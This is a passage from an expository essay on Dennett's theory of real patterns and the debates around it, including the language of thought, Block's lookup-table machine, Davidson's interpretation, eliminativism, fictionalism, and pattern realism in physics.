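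According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor first argued that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed sentence-like representations. Later arguments started from features of thought that such representations would explain.

One of these features is productivity, the ability to think an enormous number of new thoughts. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block cites George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. A human brain has only about 10¹¹ nerve cells, so it can't set aside even one cell for each sentence. But if it builds thoughts out of parts, tens of thousands of words and a set of rules are enough.

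Dennett puts a similar argument in terms of engineering. Giving a system ten percent more inputs, or ten percent more words to recognise, tends to make its insides many times more complicated. The brain has avoided this problem, and human language was the only model anyone had of a system of representation that could grow almost without limit. Dennett thought this "what else could it be?" argument was a good reason to pursue the language-of-thought hypothesis, though he noted that every model of it so far had run into the same problem. The argument is weaker now that neural networks produce endless new sentences without anyone having programmed a mental grammar into them, though they may have developed something like one in training.

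Another feature is systematicity, and *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets out the argument from it. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the sentences have the same parts. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other, and thoughts must therefore have parts too. If they had none, we might expect to meet people who could think only one of the two. Similarly, a tourist with a phrase book may be able to say in a foreign language that the station is behind the church, but not that the church is behind the station.

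In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn turned this into a challenge to connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units. They accepted that such networks have representations but said that connectionism, unlike the classical approach, was not committed to representations built out of parts. *Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that some connectionists dismissed the alleged regularities. Others, such as Paul Smolensky, tried to explain them with a new kind of model. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) defends the challenge and argues that thought is systematic.

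Even if he is right, the argument shows only that thoughts have parts, not that each belief people attribute to one another matches a stored sentence. A person's brain might put together structured thoughts when they read or plan, yet contain nothing like a sentence that underlies their confidence that the floor will hold them.

### Bars without a rule

Dennett accuses Fodor's supporters of confusing two empirical claims. The first, which he considers confirmed beyond doubt, is that people's behaviour contains the pattern the intentional stance describes. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. *Real Patterns* uses a second set of frames to show how the pattern in behaviour could exist without a matching one in the brain.

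The program that made these frames had no rule for where a bar begins or ends. For the top frame, it scattered black dots around five evenly spaced lines, most thickly near each line, so the black thins out gradually into white. Dennett then made the middle and bottom frames by repeatedly applying what he calls a contrast enhancer, which picks three dots at random, one above another, and gives all three the colour of the majority. Bars with visible edges appeared.

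The edges appear because voting exaggerates small majorities. If each dot in a column has a probability p of being black, three of them will have a black majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. A column that starts 70% black therefore becomes 78% black after one vote. If later votes were always among dots that had not voted together before, the column would reach 88% and then 96%. A column that starts 30% black would fall to 22%, 12% and 4%. Only columns close to 50% stay mixed for long, and these become the edges.

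Dennett thinks language sharpens beliefs, as it does desires. Words are discrete, but the brain states behind them may not be, so people who put a belief into words often commit themselves to something more definite than they had in mind. Paul Churchland compares a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. Someone who went only by what people say could easily conclude that their beliefs are sentences in their heads.

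Dennett argues that behaviour can make sense even if no inner rule directs it, because evolution and learning keep what works. The shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird contains no statement of them. In the same way, a brain could come to follow a wise rule of thought without representing the rule anywhere.

The second set of frames shows that we need not infer a crisp inner rule from a crisp pattern, but such a rule may still exist, as it did in frames A to E. Dennett himself concludes only that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence.

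The two kinds of frame also differ slightly. The bar-code rule nearly always puts an edge at every tenth dot, whereas voting often puts it one dot to the side. Dennett replies that he could reduce the difference by fine tuning, and that it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both patterns bar code. This is reasonable for predicting the next dot, but someone who wants to know how the frames were made should look at the displaced edges.

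In people, Fodor's and Dennett's views can be tested on cases where it is doubtful what someone believes. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist, a colleague of Dennett's, to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. If beliefs are stored sentences, he either had "rabbits are birds" stored or he didn't. Dennett thinks that in some confused cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly what a person believes. The evidence would favour Fodor if psychologists kept finding definite answers in such cases and those answers explained other things the people did, and Dennett if the answers changed with the wording of the question.

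### Mary, Ruth and Sally

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, retells Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like, so she has Mary's program in a different body. Sally acts as Ruth does but computes what to do by a different method, just as one calculator might multiply 37 by 24 digit by digit and another might add up 24 copies of 37. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, so she may be a poor model of Mary's psychology. But attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally predicts her actions as well as attributing them to Ruth does, so the three are the same from the intentional stance.

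Stich explains why Dennett wanted belief not to depend on which program a person runs. People differ in nature and upbringing, and Dennett saw no more reason to think they share a program than to think their brains are chemically identical. If believing that snow is white meant running a particular program, psychologists might discover that there was no such belief. Dennett thought this would threaten morality, because someone who can't truly believe or want anything can't act responsibly.

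Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, also holds that folk psychology places no substantive constraint on the mind's internal workings, and that the success of connectionism therefore could not refute it. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues instead that the ordinary view of people as thinkers who have concepts and draw inferences itself supports a language of thought, and is therefore in tension with connectionism.

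Sally is less of a problem for inner-state realism than she seems. Block describes two machines that draw inferences from English sentences. One stores the sentences in English and applies complicated rules to them, while the other translates them into an artificial language that needs only simple rules. Block says that if Martians differed from us in this way, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. An inner-state realist can agree, since both machines contain states that carry the content of the sentences and affect what the machine does. Sally is a counterexample only if her program has no such states, and Dennett's description leaves this open.

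### A machine that looks up every answer

Block's main example is a machine that clearly lacks such internal states. Its programmers consider everything a person could type to open a conversation and write one sensible reply to each. They then write a reply to everything the person could type next, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The result is a branching tree of stored conversations. The machine only follows the branch that matches what the person has typed so far and prints the next reply.

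This machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, and we could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as we predict hers. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. He was attacking definitions of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. The example is just as awkward for Dennett, who says being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

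If the table machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant. One might object that the intelligence of any computer comes from its programmers, but Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own.

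We also have a more specific reason to deny that the machine has beliefs. If you tell it that your name is Tom, it may call you Tom ten minutes later. When Aunt Bertha learns your name, presumably one lasting change occurs in her and affects everything she later says that depends on your name. In the machine, only its place in the tree changes, and the programmers have written a separate reply for each way the conversation could continue.

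Dennett's criterion for real patterns doesn't exclude the machine. The table is enormous, but a description of Aunt Bertha's beliefs and habits would compress it a great deal, so there is a real pattern of belief in the replies. Dennett could say that the pattern is the programmers' work, but he would then have to consider how the replies came about as well as what they are.

A more common reply is that no such machine could exist. If the person can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there are 10⁶⁰ branches after twenty turns. The Sun has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so a table that used one atom per branch would need as many atoms as a thousand Suns. Block's own estimate is far higher. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of Miller's 10³⁰ sentences make sense and that an hour's test contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree would be smaller than a list of these strings,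 because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the person types half of the sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block answers that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that the table could be smaller if the conversation were in Basic English, which has 850 words, and if the machine were as bored and rambling as many people would be after an hour of conversation. The machine could also use tricks, like Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". This part of his answer is less convincing, because to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations from a store small enough to build, a machine would have to exploit what different conversations have in common. The better it did this, the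 less obvious it would be that it understood nothing.

Whether the size of the table matters depends on what Dennett is claiming. If he is defining belief, the definition has to be right about every possible system, and anyone who agrees that the table machine has no beliefs should reject it. If he is only claiming that every predictable system we could meet has beliefs, the size of the table is a good defence. Something that talks sensibly for an hour can't be using a complete table, because no such table would fit in the universe. But then its behaviour is evidence of belief partly because of what we can infer from it about the system's inner workings. Block makes a similar point when he says that people who define intelligence as responding sensibly without a combinatorial explosion have put a condition on the inner process, which is what Block was arguing for.

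Such a condition would not exclude another of Block's examples, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. A longer conversation would need only more of the same calculation. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, but that is much less obvious than it is for the table. If someone told the robot their name, something would change in the simulated brain, and this one change would affect many later replies, as it does in you.

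### A body run by remote control

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke's counterexample puts the thinking in another place. In the version in the lecture notes *Instrumentalism and Interpretationism*, a controller on Mars operates a puppet by radio. If the controller is rational, the intentional stance predicts the puppet's behaviour well, yet it seems false that the puppet believes or wants anything. (A nearer controller would make a better example, since radio signals take at least three minutes to arrive from Mars, and the puppet would pause for six minutes before answering a question.)

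The notes suggest that Dennett could require the causes of the behaviour to lie inside the subject, which would commit him to a claim about the inside, but a weak one. He could also say that the believer is the controller, or the controller and the puppet together. Either answer seems good enough, because the example is about where the system ends and not about how it works. But neither helps with Block's machine, because everything that produces its replies is inside it by the time the conversation starts. Block contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The machine's programmers never hear them.

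Block finds that causes matter in the same way for simple actions. The same series of movements may be a throw or a dance to get ants off one's body, depending on its mental cause.

### Quarters and balboas

Some philosophers think that even the right kind of inner cause is not enough. John Searle argues that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything, and that its intentionality would still be derived from its users, whereas human thoughts have original intentionality. Fodor agreed with Searle about artefacts. When Dennett proposed to begin a discussion of misrepresentation with a vending machine that accepts a worthless disc as a coin, Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because such machines have only derived intentionality. Fred Dretske tried to explain where original intentionality comes from. On his account, a state represents what it has the function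 of indicating, and an animal's states can gain such functions through learning, without anyone assigning them.

Dennett used a vending machine to argue that there is no such division. The machine goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless discs also trigger Q, and accepting them is a mistake. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which trigger Q too. Accepting a US quarter is now a mistake, as accepting a quarter-balboa would have been in the United States. The machine's insides haven't changed, so nobody could learn what Q is about by examining them.

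Searle and Dretske could accept all this about vending machines, since the owner decides what the machine is for. But Dennett says the same is true of people. On his view, natural selection designed us, in effect, as survival machines for our genes, and our states get their meaning from the jobs they do in that design, so our intentionality is derived too.

Natural selection has no thoughts or purposes of its own, so human purposes can't derive from it the way the vending machine's purpose derives from an engineer's. Dennett would be safer saying that people and machines both get their functions from their histories, but that those histories differ. This still counts against the idea that aboutness is a special property one could find by looking inside a person. But it leaves room for Dretske's distinction between a creature that learns what its states indicate and a device whose owner decides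 this for it. Under that distinction, a machine that learned what its states indicate would be grouped with the creature.

### What a predictable system must have inside

The coin detector can't detect that it is in Panama. But if it gained new senses and abilities, as the improved thermostat did, and could read signs and talk to customers, it would soon register the move, and its inner states would change to suit its new surroundings. Dennett describes this as a constraint in two directions. If the inner state is held fixed, the system works properly only in a very specific environment, and if the environment changes, the inner state changes in response.

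People have limits of this kind too. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is exactly like Earth except for some difference that nobody there could detect, such as the chemical composition of what they call water. Someone transported there in an instant could not detect the move, just as the coin detector could not detect its move to Panama. But Twin Earth has to be an almost perfect copy of Earth, down to the scuff marks on the neighbour's shoes, whereas Panama needed to resemble the coin detector's original surroundings much less closely.

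Dennett therefore concedes that his apparently shallow criterion severely constrains what is inside a real believer. If we can use the intentional stance to predict something's behavior as richly as we predict a person's, it will have inner states that work as representations of its surroundings. In 1981 he expected some much weakened version of the language of thought to prove correct, though Stich reports that Dennett doubted that people have separate stores of beliefs and desires written in a neural code.

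This concession removes much of the disagreement about actual people and animals. Both sides expect them to have inner states that carry information and help cause behaviour, leaving aside the argument that physical causes leave nothing for higher-level states to cause. Researchers who search for beliefs inside language models are also looking for such states. The concession does not resolve the case of Block's machine, because the constraint concerns what it takes to build a predictable system in practice.

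The two sides also disagree about what makes an inner state a representation. Dennett says that a state can be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. Suppose a neuroscientist claims to have found the sentence "there is milk in the fridge" among a man's stored beliefs, but the man keeps going out to buy milk and complains that he has none. Dennett would say that the neuroscientist has misread the sentence. Fodor could agree, but he could also say that the man has the belief and that something is preventing its usual effects.

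Dennett and inner-state realists also disagree about how closely inner states have to match the beliefs that people attribute to one another. Nearly everyone believes that the Atlantic is wider than a bathtub, but few people have ever thought about it, and it would be odd if each of them had a sentence in their head that said so. An inner-state realist can reply that people would work it out at once from other beliefs they have stored. That is plausible, but it allows that a great many beliefs have no inner state of their own, which is a large part of what Dennett wanted.

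## Beliefs as interpretation or as error

If many beliefs have no inner state of their own, something else must determine whether a person has them. Donald Davidson holds that correct interpretation does this. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, gives the formula usually associated with this view, that "she believes that it is raining" is true if and only if an interpreter could attribute that belief to her so as to predict her behaviour. It is harder to say what makes an interpretation correct, and whether more than one could be correct.

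### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson built on a thought experiment by W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist tentatively translates this as "rabbit", then tests the translation by saying the word when other rabbits appear and watching whether people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached parts of a rabbit. A rival linguist could translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and make this fit by changing the translations of other words, such as the local words for "one" and "the same". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do, yet contradict each other, and that neither would be the right one. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

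Both philosophers also had a general method for producing rival interpretations, according to *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005). The method pairs every object with something else, such as the region of space it fills. "Fido" then refers to a region, and "is a dog" is true of the regions that dogs fill. "Fido is a dog" is still true in the same circumstances, so nobody could detect the change from how people use the sentence.

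Two theories in physics can also fit all the evidence, but Quine thought translation had a further problem. Two incompatible translations could both fit the same arrangement of every particle in the universe, so not even a complete physics would decide between them. Rorty (1997), in *Davidson between Wittgenstein and Tarski*, doubts that this shows anything special about translation. He accepts that many conditions bear on whether someone has a belief, but doesn't see why that complexity should mean there is no fact of the matter.

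Davidson's version, radical interpretation, adds the speaker's beliefs to the problem. What a woman says when she looks out of the window depends on what her words mean and on what she thinks the weather is, and the interpreter knows neither. In Davidson's solution, the interpreter notes which sentences she accepts in which circumstances, and assumes that she is largely rational and largely right about her surroundings. Philosophers call this assumption charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. If she utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, the sentence probably means that it is raining, because an interpreter who translates it as "the sun is out" has to suppose that she is wrong about the weather every time.

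### Celsius and Fahrenheit

More than one interpretation may pass this test, but Davidson thought this was harmless. Air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius at once, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. *A Defense of Derangement* quotes another of his examples. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. In both series the middle option is halfway between the others, and multiplying each number in the first series by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second.

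In a passage that Engel quotes, Davidson says that we use our own sentences to measure other minds, much as we use numbers to measure weight. The facts are whatever stays the same under every adequate assignment of sentences or numbers, and any other differences between assignments come from the choice of scale.

Kirk Ludwig objects that people apply the concept of belief to others on the basis of behaviour, but to themselves directly. If the concept were only a tool for making sense of behaviour, two interpretations that did this equally well might both be right. But a woman who is thinking about a rabbit does not seem to need evidence to know that she isn't thinking about its undetached parts. Davidson could reply that if she says so, an interpreter has to translate that remark too, and can do so under either interpretation. This shows that the interpreter can't tell which one is right,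 but not that there is nothing to know.

### The case of Ella

Dennett accepts Quine's indeterminacy but thinks the comparison with temperature understates it. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but each simplifies her in a different way, so their predictions sometimes differ. Over the years, each is right in some of these disagreements, and neither can find anything in the results that would help improve his account. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

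Suppose that she does. Dennett says it need not follow that Brown understood her better, however obvious that seems. Jones can count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett admits that the evidence would come to favour Brown in the last moments, and that someone who looked closely enough at her brain might have predicted the outcome earlier. But that person would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore such detail.

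He thinks some interpretations can be refuted. For example, an interpreter who insists that Ella thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, and so did not believe the gun was loaded, is simply wrong.

This indeterminacy is stronger than Davidson's because Brown's account cannot be converted into Jones's. Two people whose thermometers use different scales will never bet against each other on whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones bet against each other on whether Ella will live. They also disagree about which of her actions belong to the pattern and which are noise. By Davidson's test, only what their accounts share would be a fact, so there might be no fact about whether Ella had intended to die. Dennett thinks Davidson could accept this, but Davidson could then no longer call indeterminacy trivial.

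Brons (2019), in *Patterns, noise, and Beliefs*, takes a position between the two. He argues that a belief is richer than any sentence used to report it, so different sentences can describe the same belief, though some are misleading or even false in some contexts. On this view, Brown and Jones might both describe Ella fairly well in general, but one could still be wrong about her intention to die.

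### Would more data settle it?

Two interpreters can disagree and still predict equally well, though Dennett's critics might expect one to do better eventually. Suppose Brown and Jones each predict the answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are right 850 times and both are wrong 50 times. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right on 50 of those, so each is right 90% of the time overall.

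The tie would last for ever only if each won exactly half of the disagreements in the long run, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If Brown's true rate were 55%, it would take about 400 disagreements, or 4,000 predictions, for his expected lead to exceed what chance would normally produce. At 51%, it would take about 10,000 disagreements, or 100,000 predictions, which is five a day for 55 years. So a permanent tie is unlikely, but it is quite possible that neither would pull clearly ahead in Ella's lifetime.

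A third person could also do better than either of them by following both. When Brown and Jones agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, the third person can give even odds. By the measure used for the bar-code frames, correcting either man's errors takes about 469 bits per 1,000 predictions, and correcting the third person's takes about 379. With enough predictions, this saving would exceed the bits needed to state both accounts. The extra data would then favour neither Brown nor Jones. The third person would give even odds on Ella's suicide, without saying what she intended.

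Dennett could take this as support, since everything Ella does would leave the question open. But someone who didn't know a hidden fact would also be expected to give even odds. An inner-state realist will say there was such a fact in Ella's head. Dennett can't use his argument against that view, because he says himself that a stable indeterminacy is possible *if* Fodor's explanation of the pattern is wrong.

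Some disagreements cannot be settled with more data. In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. For example, a calculator might answer 10 when someone adds 60 and 50. One observer thinks it is adding and makes mistakes when the total is above 99, while the other thinks it is correctly doing a kind of arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 99. Ella's case is more troubling because Brown and Jones expect different things to happen, but that also makes it much easier to use evidence to choose between their views.

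### Rorty and the astrologers

Brown and Jones at least agree that their success has something to do with Ella. Dennett presents Richard Rorty as denying even this. On Dennett's reading, Rorty thinks no form of realism could explain why the intentional stance works, and might attribute its apparent success to the way people who talk about beliefs encourage one another.

Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish folk psychology from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns they think they see in events. His own answer is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the astrologers' patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". He adds that a sailor off the coast of Maine will do better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the hazards are.

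The comparison with astrology works against anyone who thinks the success of folk psychology is an illusion, but Rorty's own statement of his view is less vulnerable to it. Rorty writes that we are just as much in touch with reality when we describe something in terms of beliefs as when we describe it in terms of atoms. He sees all vocabularies as tools, with no deeper gap between them than between a small screwdriver and a large wrench. Since some tools are better than others for a given job, he could agree that folk psychology wins more bets than astrology, but he would refuse to add that it wins because it corresponds to the world.

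In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replies to Rorty with the example of the Belgian gold in Fort Knox. The gold serves its purpose in the world economy as long as people believe it is there. If someone secretly moved it, the economy would carry on as before, but the gold would be somewhere else. Dennett thinks any vocabulary needs some way to mark this difference. According to Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett continued to insist in later exchanges that our theories had better fit the way things are if we want to survive.

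A remark of Rorty's suggests another way to defend the view that Dennett attributes to him. In *Daniel Dennett on Intrinsicality*, Rorty (2010) asks when we have to explain a thing and when it is enough to explain why people think it exists. The Copernicans did not have to explain the sun's motion, only why people believed that it moved. Perhaps we could likewise explain why people talk about beliefs without supposing that there are any. But the Copernicans still needed the Earth's rotation to explain why people could predict the sunrise. Anyone who explains beliefs away will also need some fact about people to explain why predictions based on belief talk come true. The obvious candidate is a regularity in people's behaviour, which is all Dennett means by a pattern of belief.

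### Churchland and the science to come

Paul Churchland accepts that the predictions come true, and Dennett quotes him calling folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement". But Churchland regards it as a theory, and a theory can be useful and still be false. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that it tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, that it has barely progressed since the ancient Greeks, and that it does not fit with the rest of science. Chemists used to explain burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, but they later concluded that it did not exist. Churchland expects neuroscientists to conclude the same about beliefs.

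Dennett calls this a hunch. He agrees that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but that description might take far too much effort to use.

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, replies on Churchland's behalf that Churchland wants a complete explanation, however long, so convenience should not matter. Champagne compares two text messages about where somebody is. One lists the position and velocity of every particle in the person's body, and the other says that the person is sitting in a certain room. Someone could work out the second message from the first, but not the reverse. A materialist may also suspect that noise exists only in descriptions, since matter is never ambiguous.

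Champagne then rejects this reply because no science meets such a standard. Newton's laws are valuable because they replace long tables of planetary positions, and they do so by leaving things out. A ban on noise would also rule out neuroscience.

That seems right, but Churchland has a better reply. His new theory need not list every particle. It could compress behaviour as folk psychology does, with fewer exceptions. Nor would people have to do the calculations in their heads. They once judged tomorrow's weather by the colour of the evening sky, and now they look at a computer's forecast. Maraguat reports that Dennett raised the opposite possibility, that predictions from neuroscience might be worse than those based on what people say about themselves, and that it would then be a pity if neuroscience replaced folk psychology anyway.

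By Dennett's criterion, a pattern remains real when someone finds a better one, so the arrival of Churchland's theory would not show that there had never been any beliefs. Churchland can reply that phlogiston theory also made some correct predictions. Its supporters could explain why a candle goes out under a glass jar by saying that the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. If successful prediction were enough, phlogiston would be real. Dennett would have to say that the regularities in burning were real, but that phlogiston was supposed to be a substance, and there is no such substance. On his view, beliefs are different because they were never supposed to be anything more than the pattern. This is a good answer only if that is what people mean when they talk about beliefs.

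### Belief talk as a useful fiction

Mental fictionalists think that talk about the mind suggests much more than a pattern. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), Adam Toon argues that we talk as if everyone had an inner world full of representations, and that this is a metaphor taken from public representations such as speech and writing. In his view there is no such inner world, but the metaphor is a good way to describe what people are able and inclined to do. Kendall Walton gives a similar example. Saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot tells a listener where to find it on a map, even though Italy is not a boot. Toon therefore disagrees with Churchland about whether to keep talking this way, because he thinks the metaphor is useful enough to keep.

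Dennett has sometimes sounded like a fictionalist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him as writing that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, though talk of them is "practically indispensable". They object that what a creature doesn't really have can't help it survive. Dennett replies that, by the same argument, a low centre of gravity couldn't help keep a sailboat from capsizing. A fictionalist could similarly say that the boat stays upright because of where its weight is, and that a creature survives because of what it is disposed to do.

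Fictionalism has its own difficulty, because pretending seems to be a mental state. If all talk of beliefs is make-believe, the people who engage in it seem to need minds in just the sense the theory denies. A fictionalist can reply that make-believe is a kind of behavior. Children who treat tree stumps as bears run away from them, for example, and we can describe the game by its rules and the children's movements. But the fictionalist would have to describe the whole practice of talking about minds in this way, which is much harder.

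Toon and Dennett can agree on everything a person will do and on the regularities in their behavior, but they disagree about whether "she believes that it is raining" is literally true. If a neuroscientist found that nothing in the woman's head matched this sentence, Toon could go on using it as a figure of speech, whereas Dennett would say that she really does believe that it is raining.

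## Pattern realism for the objects of every science

Since 2000, several philosophers have argued that Dennett's criterion explains why we should accept liquids as real, along with everything else above fundamental physics. Toon and Dennett could have had the same disagreement about liquids. What the water in a glass does follows from what its molecules do, so someone could call "there is a liquid in the glass" a useful figure of speech, though hardly anyone does.

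Dennett (1994) had already taken a step in this direction in *Get Real*. He grants that an unimaginably long list of physical conditions could replace any description in terms of beliefs and predict just as well. But the same is true of "is a herbivore". The universe will not support life forever, so some finite list of particle arrangements would pick out every herbivore that will ever exist. Dennett still calls the patterns biologists describe "perfectly real".

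### Rainforest realism

Don Ross turned the criterion into a general theory of existence in *Rainforest Realism* (2000). The title plays on Quine's taste for desert landscapes, by which he meant theories that admit as few kinds of things as possible. Ross admits whatever kinds of things the sciences need, including molecules and markets, if they meet the conditions in his definition, which Champagne quotes.

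First, a real pattern must be projectible "under at least one physically possible perspective". A pattern is projectible if it supports predictions about unexamined cases. Boyle's law is projectible because halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature will also double the pressure in a cylinder that someone fills tomorrow. If all the coins in a man's pocket happen to be silver, Dennett's criterion alone would count this as a pattern in the data, because "all silver" is a short description of them. But that description is no guide to the next coin he picks up.

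The laws of physics must allow something to occupy the perspective, but the occupant need not be human. Ross can therefore ignore Laplace's demon. He can also ignore Nozick's Martians, if no physically possible creature could follow every particle on Wall Street.

Second, the pattern must encode information about some structure more efficiently than the bit map does. A bit map of a litre of helium at ordinary temperature and pressure would need six numbers to give the position and velocity of each of more than 10²² atoms, while Boyle's law relates only the gas's pressure and volume at a fixed temperature.

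Third, some aspect of the structure must be impossible to track from that perspective without the pattern. Otherwise any collection of things could count as a further object. Ladyman and Ross give the example of an object made up of someone's left nostril, the capital of Namibia and Miles Davis's last trumpet solo. Each part may be a real pattern, but nobody could learn more by tracking the three together than by tracking them separately.

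James Ladyman and Ross developed the theory in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), written with David Spurrett and John Collier. In the Mindscape interview *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity*, Ladyman credits Dennett with the book's central idea, that "to be is to be a real pattern". The book keeps the projectibility requirement but changes the other two requirements. It measures efficiency by logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce the data from a very short description. It also requires, roughly, that no physically possible computer could make the same predictions with less computation from some other real pattern.

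The change to logical depth helps with the chess player in the Game of Life, where the intentional stance saved an enormous amount of work but could not reproduce the grid. The last requirement makes explicit that a real pattern must not be redundant. McAllister argues that such criteria still fail to separate real patterns from unreal ones, so if any pattern is real, all are.

Ross says that reality consists of real patterns "all the way down", which seems to leave nothing for the patterns to be patterns in. Life has cells at the bottom, but Ladyman warns in *Patterns All The Way Up* that this is one way Life is misleading. The most fundamental confirmed physics is incomplete, and he sees no need to assume a lowest level. The criterion doesn't need one, since it only compares a description with a more detailed description of the same thing, and the more detailed description may itself be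 about patterns.

### Fluids, phonons and electrons

David Wallace (2024) uses the criterion in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* to explain how physicists can describe one thing in several ways that seem incompatible. He considers a sealed box of fluid. In one description, it contains atoms and empty space. In another, it contains a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid flow from the physics of atoms. For some fluids, especially dilute gases, they have also calculated quantities such as viscosity, and the results match experiments. It would therefore be odd to say the two descriptions are about unrelated things.

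In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the slowest variations in how the particles are distributed, not to any collection of particles. He objects to the suggestion that the fluid is simply all the atoms taken together, because scattered, separate atoms are very different from a continuum.

Atoms are not fundamental, and neither are electrons or perhaps even space and time. This counts against another suggestion, that only the atoms exist and the fluid is a convenient fiction. Someone who accepts only what is fundamental would have to say that scientists, and everything in every confirmed theory, are fictions.

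Wallace himself answers with a principle he calls Dennett's Criterion. He treats a large-scale object as a pattern and counts it as real if theories that include it are useful, particularly in explaining and predicting. The fluid easily meets this test.

A clearer case is the phonon, which physicists call a quasi-particle. The atoms in a crystal pull on their neighbours as if springs connected them, so a disturbance spreads through the crystal as a wave. According to quantum mechanics, the energy of each kind of wave comes in equal steps, and a phonon is one of these steps. Physicists treat the vibrations of the whole crystal as a gas of phonons, which travel, collide and carry heat. A phonon can cross a diamond while each atom only vibrates about its own position. The phonon is not identical to any group of atoms, because the wave involves atoms throughout the crystal.

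Wallace points out that electrons are patterns in the excitations of quantum fields, much as phonons are patterns in the motion of atoms. If being a pattern in something else made phonons only a way of describing atoms, and not real particles, then electrons would not be real either.

Wallace uses patterns to relate the objects at one level to those at a lower level, whereas Ladyman and Ross use them to relate objects to the phenomena at the same level. Wallace says the criterion leaves some questions open, such as what it means to count patterns and make general claims about them. It may also count more things as real than people expect. He originally used it to argue that the many worlds of one interpretation of quantum mechanics are real, because they are patterns in the evolving quantum state. Someone could accept his account of phonons and still doubt that these worlds explain enough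 to meet the criterion.

### What makes something an object?

John Haugeland objected in *Pattern and Being* (1993) that knowing data are compressible is not enough to know what makes something an object. For example, "ten black, ten white, repeat" compresses frame D of the dots, but we still can't tell from it whether the frame contains five objects, one striped object or none.

Haugeland also found two definitions of "pattern" in *Real Patterns*: an orderly arrangement of elements, whether or not anyone notices it, and something that an observer could recognise. He argued that combining them would imply that people recognise a pattern by first recognising its elements, which is often false.

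Dennett replied that any nonrandom series has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. By "recognise" he meant only telling things apart and reacting differently to them. The pattern in a large version of frame F therefore counts as recognisable even though no person could find it, which removes the earlier difficulty.

He also denied that recognising a pattern requires recognising its parts. Although the written words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letter, someone reading a distant sign may recognise "boat" from its context and only then make out the "b".

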